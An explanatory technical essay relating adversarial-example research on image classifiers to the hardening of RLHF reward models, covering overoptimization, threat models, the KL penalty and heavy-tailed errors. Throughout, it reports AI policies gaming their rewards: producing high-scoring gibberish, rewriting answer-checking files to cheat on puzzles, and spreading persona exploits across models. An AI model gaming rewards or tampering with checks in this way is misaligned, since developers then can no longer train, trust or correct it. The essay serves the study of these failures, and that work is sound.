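# What research on adversarially robust classifiers predicts for hardening reward models

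## Reward models, adversarial examples and why the two are compared

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to reflect the response's quality. Developers train it to agree with human or AI preferences between responses, then train a language model to write responses that score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a common step in turning a model that only continues text into one that answers questions. The score is an imperfect measure of quality, and training often turns up bad responses that score well. An exploit is a kind of response that the reward model scores well above its true quality. Hardening a reward model means changing it to try to make it harder to exploit.

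Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can cause an accurate classifier to mislabel it. They have proposed many defenses, most of which failed. Anyone who hopes to harden a reward model, or has to judge a claim that someone has done so, would want to know how much of this record applies to reward models.

### Learning a score from comparisons

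The usual training data for a reward model are comparisons: a prompt $x$, two responses, and a judgment about which response is better. To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It gives every item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If we write each strength as $e^{r_i}$, the probability depends only on the gap between two scores:

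$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written $\sigma$, applied to the gap. This function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The reward model $r_\theta$ supplies the scores. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, over all pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss

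$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the chosen response scores 2 points below instead, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes its score up relative to the rejected one's. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is the most common kind of reward model. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into one number.

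A reward model's training loss constrains the differences between its scores for responses that resemble the training data. The model also scores responses unlike any in that data, but the loss does not constrain those scores.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Two labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so even an ideal reward model would contradict many of the labels. This makes a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs hard to interpret, because a disagreement may reflect a noisy label or an error in the model that an optimizer could exploit.

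### Training a policy on the score

In the second stage the developers train a language model, the policy $\pi$, to produce responses with high scores. The policy starts as a copy of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often a model that has already learned from human-written demonstrations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

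The first term is the score, and the second is a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, weighted by the coefficient $\beta$. KL divergence is the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over the policy's own responses, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If training has made a response a thousand times as likely as under the reference policy, the logarithm is 6.9, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers that response's score by 0.69.

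*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) says the penalty has two purposes. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Only the second purpose relates to exploits. Most RLHF systems still used some form of the penalty in 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

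To measure what happens when the penalty is weak, researchers on the same summarization project trained policies against one reward model, each with a different $\beta$. They then asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the scores and preferences were anti-correlated. This is overoptimization, the stage of training at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

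The most heavily optimized policy summarized a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics. Its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The words "stubbornly postponees" recur in its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a job search, and many of the summaries end in "pls halp". The researchers noted that the rough gist of each post survived. No labeler had asked for this template, but training produced it because it scored well.

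Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes the two. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy can score as well on new prompts as on old ones, but a higher score no longer means that the policy is closer to the goal.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network $f$ classified correctly and looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that would produce a wrong label $l$ of their choosing:

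$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = l, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in their legal range. Finding an exact solution is impractical for a deep network, so they used a standard optimizer to minimize a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label. This method worked on every image they tried. The network AlexNet labeled every picture in one set an ostrich after changes that a viewer could hardly detect. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

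They also found that random noise is much less effective than a deliberate search at causing errors. Networks still labeled about half of the handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could barely read them, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. A fair share of the adversarial examples built for one network also fooled networks trained from scratch on a separate half of the data, so the errors were not specific to one training run.

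Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search for the smallest change with a fixed budget, under which no pixel may move by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. An attacker under a limit of this sort is a norm-bounded attacker, and the changes open to the attacker form the perturbation set $S$. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It computes how the classifier's loss $L$ changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

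$$\delta = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label of the image $x$. One of their experiments shows the two measures that most later work relies on: clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary inputs, and robust accuracy, which is accuracy when every input is attacked. They trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It was wrong on 1.6% of ordinary test images, so its clean accuracy was 98.4%. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, it was wrong on 99% of attacked images, so its robust accuracy was 1%. A person can easily read both the ordinary and the attacked digits.

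This one-step attack is the worst the budget allows against a linear classifier, so 1% is the true figure. Researchers usually can't compute the worst case for a deep network, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, which a better attack may lower.

There is less agreement about why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to linearity. If a model adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, then moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, so with enough inputs many invisible changes add up to a large one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gave evidence against this, finding that networks behave less linearly along the attack's direction than along a random one. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) surveys other explanations.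 One is that classifiers use non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in ordinary data but that an attacker can reverse. This explanation is the most worrying for reward models, because it implies that a network can pick up exploitable patterns by learning its training data well.

### Training against the worst case

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means attacking the model, adding the successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels, and repeating as the model changes. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with their one-step attack and cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more.

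Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the remedy its standard form. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. They proposed minimizing the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the perturbation set:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model to resist it. A model with a loss near zero on this objective would be safe from every attack in $S$, including attacks nobody has thought of, but not necessarily from attacks outside $S$.

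For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step attack in smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts at a random point within the budget. Each step moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value to within that limit. After a few steps, the training algorithm updates the network on the altered image. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks using gradients would not find much higher losses.

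Their results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, already show much of what later work found. The budget was 8 levels on the 256-level brightness scale. Clean accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell as the attacks got stronger, from 56.1% against the one-step method to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

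They also trained networks on the one-step attack alone. With a large budget, those networks fitted the narrow set of examples the attack produces and had no resistance to PGD.

### How the comparison arose

Attacking a classifier and training a policy both use an optimizer to search for inputs that raise a learned function's output. PGD raises the classifier's loss within the set $S$, and policy training raises the reward model's score subject to a penalty scaled by $\beta$. The similarity is incomplete because a policy does not start from a given response and alter it slightly, but safety researchers noted it well before chat assistants were common.

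*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) linked reward functions to adversarial examples in its discussion of reward hacking, in which a system gains reward in ways its designers did not intend. The paper observes that sophisticated rewards will have to refer to abstract concepts, that neural networks will probably have to learn those concepts, and that such networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. One proposed remedy, "Adversarial Reward Functions", would make the reward function an agent that searches for situations the trained system rates highly and a human rates poorly. The paper suggests that this agent would have to be more powerful than the trained system. Readers of the classifier literature may mistake this proposal for adversarial training, which the paper covers separately under "Counterexample Resistance", with the warning that it can address only a subset of reward hacking.

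*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) applied the point directly to reward models and named their vulnerability to adversarial inputs as one possible source of exploits. But it noted that an agent acting in an environment cannot give the reward model any input it likes and has to bring about the observations that would fool it. (This restriction offers less protection with a language model, whose responses go to the reward model word for word.) The authors thought better reward models could solve the problem in principle, but whether they could do so in practice was, in their view, one of the biggest open questions about the whole approach.

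Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues made the clearest demand for robust reward models in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). The coauthors included researchers from both fields: Nicholas Carlini had broken ten published detectors of adversarial examples, and John Schulman of OpenAI had led the work on PPO, the algorithm used to train the InstructGPT policies. They argued that a network trained to maximize a learned measure of value is rewarded for finding the measure's errors, much as an attacker is for finding adversarial examples, so developers should make learned reward functions adversarially robust and "regularly test them for exploitable loopholes". They also conceded that defenses were struggling to keep up with attacks, and urged researchers not to fixate on small, norm-bounded changes.

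*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) went further on both counts. It dropped the assumption of small changes and stated that a fully robust model of human values "should be safe to optimize". That is true almost by definition, because if no optimizer can find a response that the model overrates, optimizing against the model can't cause harm through overrated responses. But research on classifiers has produced only partial robustness to small changes, and even that came with tradeoffs.

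The argument also applies to any helper model that provides feedback for training another model. When the helper's output is the training signal, training rewards exploiting the helper's errors, even if nobody intends an attack. A helper that only audits a finished model faces much less of this pressure, because its verdicts are not used to update that model's weights. How robust a reward model needs to be is disputed, since a developer may be able to correct it faster than the policy exploits it.

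Experiments have since shown that reward models do have adversarial examples and that training a policy against the score can find them. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning, with simple rewordings, with gradient-based attacks like those used on classifiers, and with policies trained against the score. The trained policies reached near-perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated, and part of the gain in score came from style. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), a policy trained only on the score learned to write nonsense that outscored reference answers from GPT-5.

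### Predictions from the classifier record

It is still unclear whether attempts to fix reward models will turn out like attempts to fix classifiers. If they do, five things should be true.

1. Reward models rely on brittle features. Part of their agreement with human judges should rest on patterns that accompany quality in ordinary responses and that a policy can produce without it. Length is an early candidate. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

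2. Protection is narrow. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained held up within its budget, and its accuracy dropped sharply shortly beyond it. A reward model trained against one kind of exploit should likewise remain open to others.

3. Adversarial training overfits. In classifiers, robust accuracy on unseen data can fall as adversarial training continues, an effect with the name robust overfitting. A reward model that trains for long on a fixed stock of exploits should get better at those and, past some point, worse at new ones.

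4. Robustness costs clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network gave up about eight percentage points. For a reward model the equivalent loss would be lower agreement with human preferences on ordinary pairs of responses.

5. Most defenses fail once the attacker adapts. An adaptive attack is one that its designers build with knowledge of the defense they mean to defeat. A hardened reward model may resist every exploit on a published list and still give way to a search aimed at it, or to a policy that trains against it for long enough.

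## How a policy in training differs from a norm-bounded attacker

A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies what the attacker can do. Most researchers who defended classifiers assumed a norm-bounded attacker. A policy in training has no such bound and can write any response. This makes it a much stronger attacker in some respects, but it lacks tools that most attacks on classifiers depend on.

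### The attacker in classifier research

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticized the field for adopting a standard attacker without asking who would attack that way. They reviewed defenses proposed on security grounds and found that more than fifty papers assumed the same rules. The attacker gets a random example from the data, may change it by at most $\epsilon$, and succeeds if the classifier then gets it wrong. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, but found no compelling example. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, and spammers create their images from scratch instead of making small changes to a given one.

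"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) sorts attackers by what they may submit. The most restricted attacker must start from a given example and change it too little for a person to notice. A less restricted one may change it visibly but must preserve the content, as when a pirate crops a video of a boxing match to get it past a copyright filter. Others may create an input from scratch, as long as it doesn't look suspicious or it carries a payload such as working malware. The least restricted attacker can submit anything.

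A policy comes closest to this last kind. The developer chooses the prompt, but the response can be any string of tokens, and the KL penalty discourages unusual responses without ruling them out.

| | Norm-bounded attacker | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting input | An image from the data | A prompt, with no response to alter |
| Limit on change | At most $\epsilon$ for every input | A penalty on average divergence from the reference policy |
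| Feedback | Usually gradients with respect to the input | Scores of its own responses |
| Scope | A separate search for each input | One set of weights for all prompts |
| Correct answer | Stays the same | True quality varies with the response |

The two limits also differ in who controls them. In classifier research, $\epsilon$ is an assumption about the attacker, who is free to ignore it. In RLHF, the developer sets $\beta$, and the training algorithm applies the penalty whether or not the policy has found an exploit, which gives the defender an advantage. But the penalty applies to an average, so a policy can move far from the reference policy on a few responses if it stays close on the rest.

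Gilmer and colleagues also tested an attacker who ignores the norm bound. They used Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, which nobody had yet broken under the standard rules. They changed only the background pixels, but by any amount. A person could still read every digit, but the classifier's robust accuracy was 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to cause an error, without using gradients or knowledge of the training data. A reward model hardened only against small edits to good responses could be just as exposed, because nothing requires a policy to stay near those responses.

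An attacker may not need to perturb inputs at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. This works against any classifier with imperfect clean accuracy, and a defense that lowers clean accuracy makes it easier. Policy training can exploit a reward model in the same way, by raising the probability of unremarkable responses that the model happens to overrate. Some loss of clean accuracy may be acceptable for a classifier that faces only small perturbations, but in a reward model the same loss gives the policy more errors to find.

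Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor of the paper, disagreed with the others on this point, and the paper records his view. He thought the number of errors mattered less than how easily an attacker could find them. His example was the one-step gradient attack, which leads straight to errors that take up no measurable share of the input space. That is a good argument about attackers with gradients, but a policy finds errors by sampling, so their frequency matters a great deal.

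### Learning from scores

PGD computes how changing each part of the input would change the score, but policy training does not. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the responses that scored above average more likely and the others less likely, using only gradients of the policy's own probabilities.

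A policy can still find severe exploits using only scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, a policy trained with no KL penalty learned this way to produce nonsense that scored highly, even though random strings of tokens scored badly.

An attack on a classifier usually computes a separate perturbation for each image. A policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an exploit reinforced on one prompt tends to appear on others. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a public example. OpenAI had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona that scored responses higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those models' outputs to fine-tune newer models, which learned to do the same.

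Researchers have studied this spread mostly in coding tasks, where the reward comes from tests instead of a reward model. The training algorithms are the same, so the results are still informative about how exploits spread, though not about which exploits a reward model has. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and let them rewrite the file that checks the answers. Two models each settled on a single trick during training. One ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles, almost always by removing the check, and the other on 61%, always by changing the target number to one it could reach.

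Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and fitted a simulator to a few of those runs. Its estimates include how much reinforcing an exploit on one problem raises the chance of exploits on the rest. The simulator could predict the onset of exploitation in runs not used to fit it, and some problems were much more likely than others to start the spread. But an exploit doesn't always generalize. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning produced exploits less readily than expected on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit available. The researchers suspected that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize exploits from one problem to another.

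An attacker on a classifier can use a pattern that fools the network on only one image. Training a policy reinforces an exploit in proportion to how often it raises the reward, so a trick that works on a single prompt gets little reinforcement when the prompt set is large and varied. The exploits that come to dominate a policy's behavior therefore tend to be general ones, which are easier for the defender to notice.

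### When the right answer can change

In the norm-bounded setting, a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so researchers can reuse the original label to grade any number of attacked images without anyone looking at them. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation, and it also supplies the labels for adversarial training. A new response from a policy has no such label. It may be better or worse than anything in the training data, so a person or an automated grader has to judge it.

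So a rising score is not evidence of an attack. It may come from real improvement, from exploitation or from both at once. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this by splitting the reward into a true part $q$ and a spurious part $s$:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Training optimizes the sum, and the objective doesn't distinguish its two parts. The policy mostly improves if good responses are easier to find than spurious ones, but quality can fall if the spurious ones are easier. It does fall in a small example in the paper, even though the reward looked predictive on the training data.

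*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, suggests that real improvement can delay exploitation. The company trained a one-billion-parameter model to write short texts under a list of rules and secretly added a bonus for the word "silver". When the model earned the main reward only by passing every rule at once, which it almost never did, "silver" appeared in half of its responses after 38 training steps. When the main reward was the average over seven rules, which the model could raise gradually, this took 77 steps. Reward that the policy can earn by improving at the task competes with the exploit for influence over each update. The word also spread early when the main reward was already at its maximum, so a task that is too easy offers no protection either.

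This competition helps explain why ordinary training is an inefficient attack. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that a policy trained well past its best point produced successful attacks on under 8% of test prompts, while a policy trained to attack did so on 100%.

### What a KL penalty allows

The KL penalty sets a price on each exploit, and the price depends on how likely the reference policy was to produce it. To see why, take a single prompt $x$ and define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

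$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting into the training objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ maximizes the penalized objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as updating a prior belief (the reference policy) on evidence (the reward). The formula is exact for the objective but only approximates real training, because algorithms such as GRPO and PPO optimize substitutes for this objective, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized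 RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026).

Now suppose that the reference policy uses some exploit with probability $p$. This is the combined probability of every response that contains the exploit, not the probability of one exact text. Suppose also that these responses all score $D$ higher than the others, which all score the same. Under $\pi^*$ the odds of the exploit are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{D/\beta}$$

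The exploit takes up more than half of all responses when these odds exceed 1. For small $p$, that happens roughly when

$$D > \beta \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

If the reference policy uses an exploit once in a million responses and $\beta = 0.05$, the threshold is $0.05 \times \ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 0.69 reward units. The exploit's share of the optimal policy's responses rises sharply around this value, from 2% at an advantage of 0.5 to 98% at an advantage of 0.9.

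An advantage of 0.69 is modest. On the Bradley-Terry scale, it means the reward model prefers the exploit to an ordinary response with probability 2/3. Rarity adds little protection because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of how rare the exploit is. An exploit a thousand times rarer needs an advantage only 0.35 larger.

The KL penalty gives the same figure. A policy that always uses the exploit, and otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions, has a divergence of $\ln(1/p) = 13.8$ nats. The penalty is $0.05 \times 13.8 = 0.69$, which is the extra reward the exploit must provide to offset it. A policy that uses the exploit in only 1% of responses has a much smaller divergence, about 0.08 nats.

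The penalty does exclude some very improbable exploits. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token strings that the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha would overrate. The best string they found scored about 2.6 points above the average response of Llama 2 chat, the reference policy. But the log-probability of that exact string under Llama was about −1,340, so with $\beta = 0.05$ it would need an advantage of 67 points to outweigh the penalty. The penalty is much less effective against a habit, such as flattery or padding, that thousands of plausible responses share.

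The penalty completely rules out only responses to which the reference policy gives zero probability. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) builds this restriction into its theory by considering only policies whose responses the reference policy could also produce. But a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability, so the restriction excludes very little in practice.

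### What a policy has to sample first

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the policy that perfect training would reach. A real policy learns only from responses it has produced, so an exploit it never produces has no effect on its training, no matter how highly the reward model would score it.

For *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues collected 19.3 million responses over 325 runs, or about 59,000 per run. If the policy's output distribution stayed fixed, a run of that length would have about a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million exploit at least once. The KL penalty would not prevent the exploit from taking over, but in most runs the policy would never sample it.

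Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a general version of this limit for a simple family of policies. They define the coverage coefficient $C$ as the largest factor by which $\pi^*$ raises the probability of any response. Informally, it is the number of responses one would have to draw from the reference policy to see a high reward by chance. In the worst case, any algorithm that learns by sampling needs a number of draws of at least the order of

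$$\min\big\{C,\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. In the example above, $C$ approaches one million as the exploit takes over. The 13.8 nats therefore have a second meaning, since $e^{13.8}$ is about the number of draws the policy may need before it sees the exploit.

The bound is for the worst case, where nothing leads the policy toward the reward. Many exploits can develop in stages. For example, an exploit might combine three independent habits, each present in 1% of the reference policy's responses, so that all three occur together once in a million responses. If only the full combination scores well, the policy can't learn it until it happens to sample all three at once. If each habit raises the score by 0.25 on its own, the policy can learn them separately, because each appears about once in a hundred responses. The gain from each habit also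 exceeds its threshold, which is $0.05 \times \ln 100 = 0.23$. The full exploit is equally rare in both cases, but only the second is a practical danger. A reward model with smooth preferences for several surface features may therefore be easier to exploit than one with an isolated, much larger error.

Prime Intellect tested how a rewarded word's rarity affects how quickly a model learns to use it. It asked the same small model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded one hidden word per run. "Forgotten", which appeared in 7.8% of stories at the start, reached half of them after 11 steps. "Copper", which started at 0.31%, took 45 steps. "Tuesday", which started at 0.16%, was in 47.7% of stories after 100 steps and still rising. These results don't support Prime Intellect's conclusion that no level of rarity is safe. With 128 responses per step, the model would produce "Tuesday" by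 chance about once every five steps, but a one-in-a-million word only about once every 7,800 steps.

How soon exploits dominate a policy's responses depends on more than how often they appear at the start. In the *SimHack* runs, some policies that began with more exploits took longer to be dominated by them. Drawing more responses per prompt could make exploits dominate sooner, as the sampling argument predicts. Presenting easy problems first could have the same effect, perhaps because correct answers to the hard ones were then too rare to compete.

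What the reference policy learned earlier can also help a policy find an exploit. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two found the way to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Under the same scoring rule, several of these models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and cheating peaked at 80 to 90% in two of them. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated. A report that a reward model withstood training should therefore name the reference policy, because it helps to determine how strong the attack was.

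### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward model's larger overestimates are usually rarer, and the threshold $D > \beta \ln(1/p)$ suggests that how well the KL penalty works depends on how quickly $p$ shrinks as $D$ grows. If $p$ shrinks fast enough, the penalty for an exploit outgrows its reward, but if $p$ shrinks slowly, some extreme exploit will be worth the penalty at any $\beta$.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance $\bar F(x)$ of a value above $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential, meaning that $e^{tx}\bar F(x)$ grows without limit for every $t > 0$. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. They prove that if $U$ is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean under the reference policy, then for every target $M$ and every $\epsilon > 0$ (here a divergence, not a pixel distance), some policy has an average reward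 above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference policy below $\epsilon$.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high score $t$ and raise the total probability of all responses scoring above it to $c/t$. These responses add at least $c$ to the average reward, and the divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

Under heavy tails the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence falls toward zero as $t$ rises. For example, if $\bar F(x) = x^{-3}$ and $c = 10$, then with $t = 1{,}000$ the policy produces an extreme response 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With $t = 100{,}000$ it produces one once in 10,000 responses, and the KL divergence is 0.002 nats. The average reward rises by about 10 or more in both cases. With a tail of $e^{-x}$, which is light by this definition, the KL divergence is about 10 nats for both values of $t$.

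If true quality $V$ is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference policy has almost the same average quality. Reward can then grow without limit while the responses are, on average, no better than before training. This is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result does not require quality and error to be independent, but it does require the score to depend only on the finished text, as a reward model's score normally does.

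Light tails remove this danger, because a limit on KL divergence then also limits the average reward. To guarantee that optimization improves quality, the authors also assume that the error is independent of quality. If it is, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. They doubt that independence holds in practice and give an example where light tails are not enough. The reward model in this example makes large errors only on responses of middling quality, so selecting for extreme scores favors those responses over excellent ones.

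Real reward models seem to have light-tailed scores, at least on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues found that Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama were approximately normal, but its scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to interpret. They also pointed out that a model with a limited input length has a maximum score, so it cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, though it may behave that way over the range that matters. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton nevertheless reported overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), and Kwa and colleagues think a dependence between error and quality explains it.

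The theorem also shows only that harmful policies exist. The sampling limit applies fully to these policies. In the example with $t = 1{,}000$, the reference policy produces a response above the threshold once in a billion draws. The authors expect the outcome to depend on how training proceeds.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Rényi divergence as the penalty. It has an adjustable order $\alpha$ and equals KL divergence in the limit $\alpha = 1$. Higher orders penalize large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. If a policy raises the probability of an exploit from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is 0.08 nats, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 4.6 nats. They proved that limiting Rényi divergence limits the rise in reward for a broad class of heavy tails.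 In one set of experiments, they made the rewards artificially heavy-tailed, for instance by raising scores to the eighth power. The gold reward rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but usually rose and leveled off with orders from 2 to 10. In another set, the extreme scores came from token-level attacks on weaknesses in the reward model, and higher orders again kept the training reward and the gold reward better aligned than the KL penalty did. Zhang and colleagues note that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the choice of penalty should matter most when a policy reaches unusual responses.

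### Where the policy is weaker and where it is stronger

The policy's main weakness as an attacker is that it must find an exploit, or some rewarded step toward one, by chance. An attacker with gradients can go directly to an error that ordinary sampling would never reveal. The policy's exploits must also earn reward across many prompts and compete with honest ways of raising the score. And the developer sets the penalty, chooses the reference policy and can halt the run, but has no such control over a stranger who attacks a deployed classifier.

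A policy in training has more room to search than a norm-bounded attacker, and more attempts. It doesn't have to stay near a response whose quality is already known. Gilmer and colleagues observed that a social media site might ban an attacker after one bad upload, but a reward model scores every response in a run, and each failure helps improve the next attempt. The developer normally freezes the reward model before training begins, so every update responds to the actual defense. In this sense, policy training is an adaptive attack that nobody has to design. Once an exploit succeeds, it can spread to prompts where the policy had never tried it, and there is no label carried over from a known response to show that the new responses are bad.

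For hardening a reward model, how often the reference policy produces an exploit, or something partway to it, matters more than how far the exploit is from a good response. An exploit that appears in one response in a thousand is therefore urgent even if it looks nothing like the training data, while a tiny edit that flips the reward model's judgment may never matter if the policy can't reach it.

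## Finding what the reward model relies on

To remove exploits before training a policy, a developer has to know which properties of a response raise its score. People want some of these properties, such as a correct answer. Others only tend to accompany good responses, and a policy that learns to produce them without making the response better has found an exploit. Research on image classifiers gives a precise way to separate the two kinds of property.

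### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and they write the two classes as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

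$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker can choose from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

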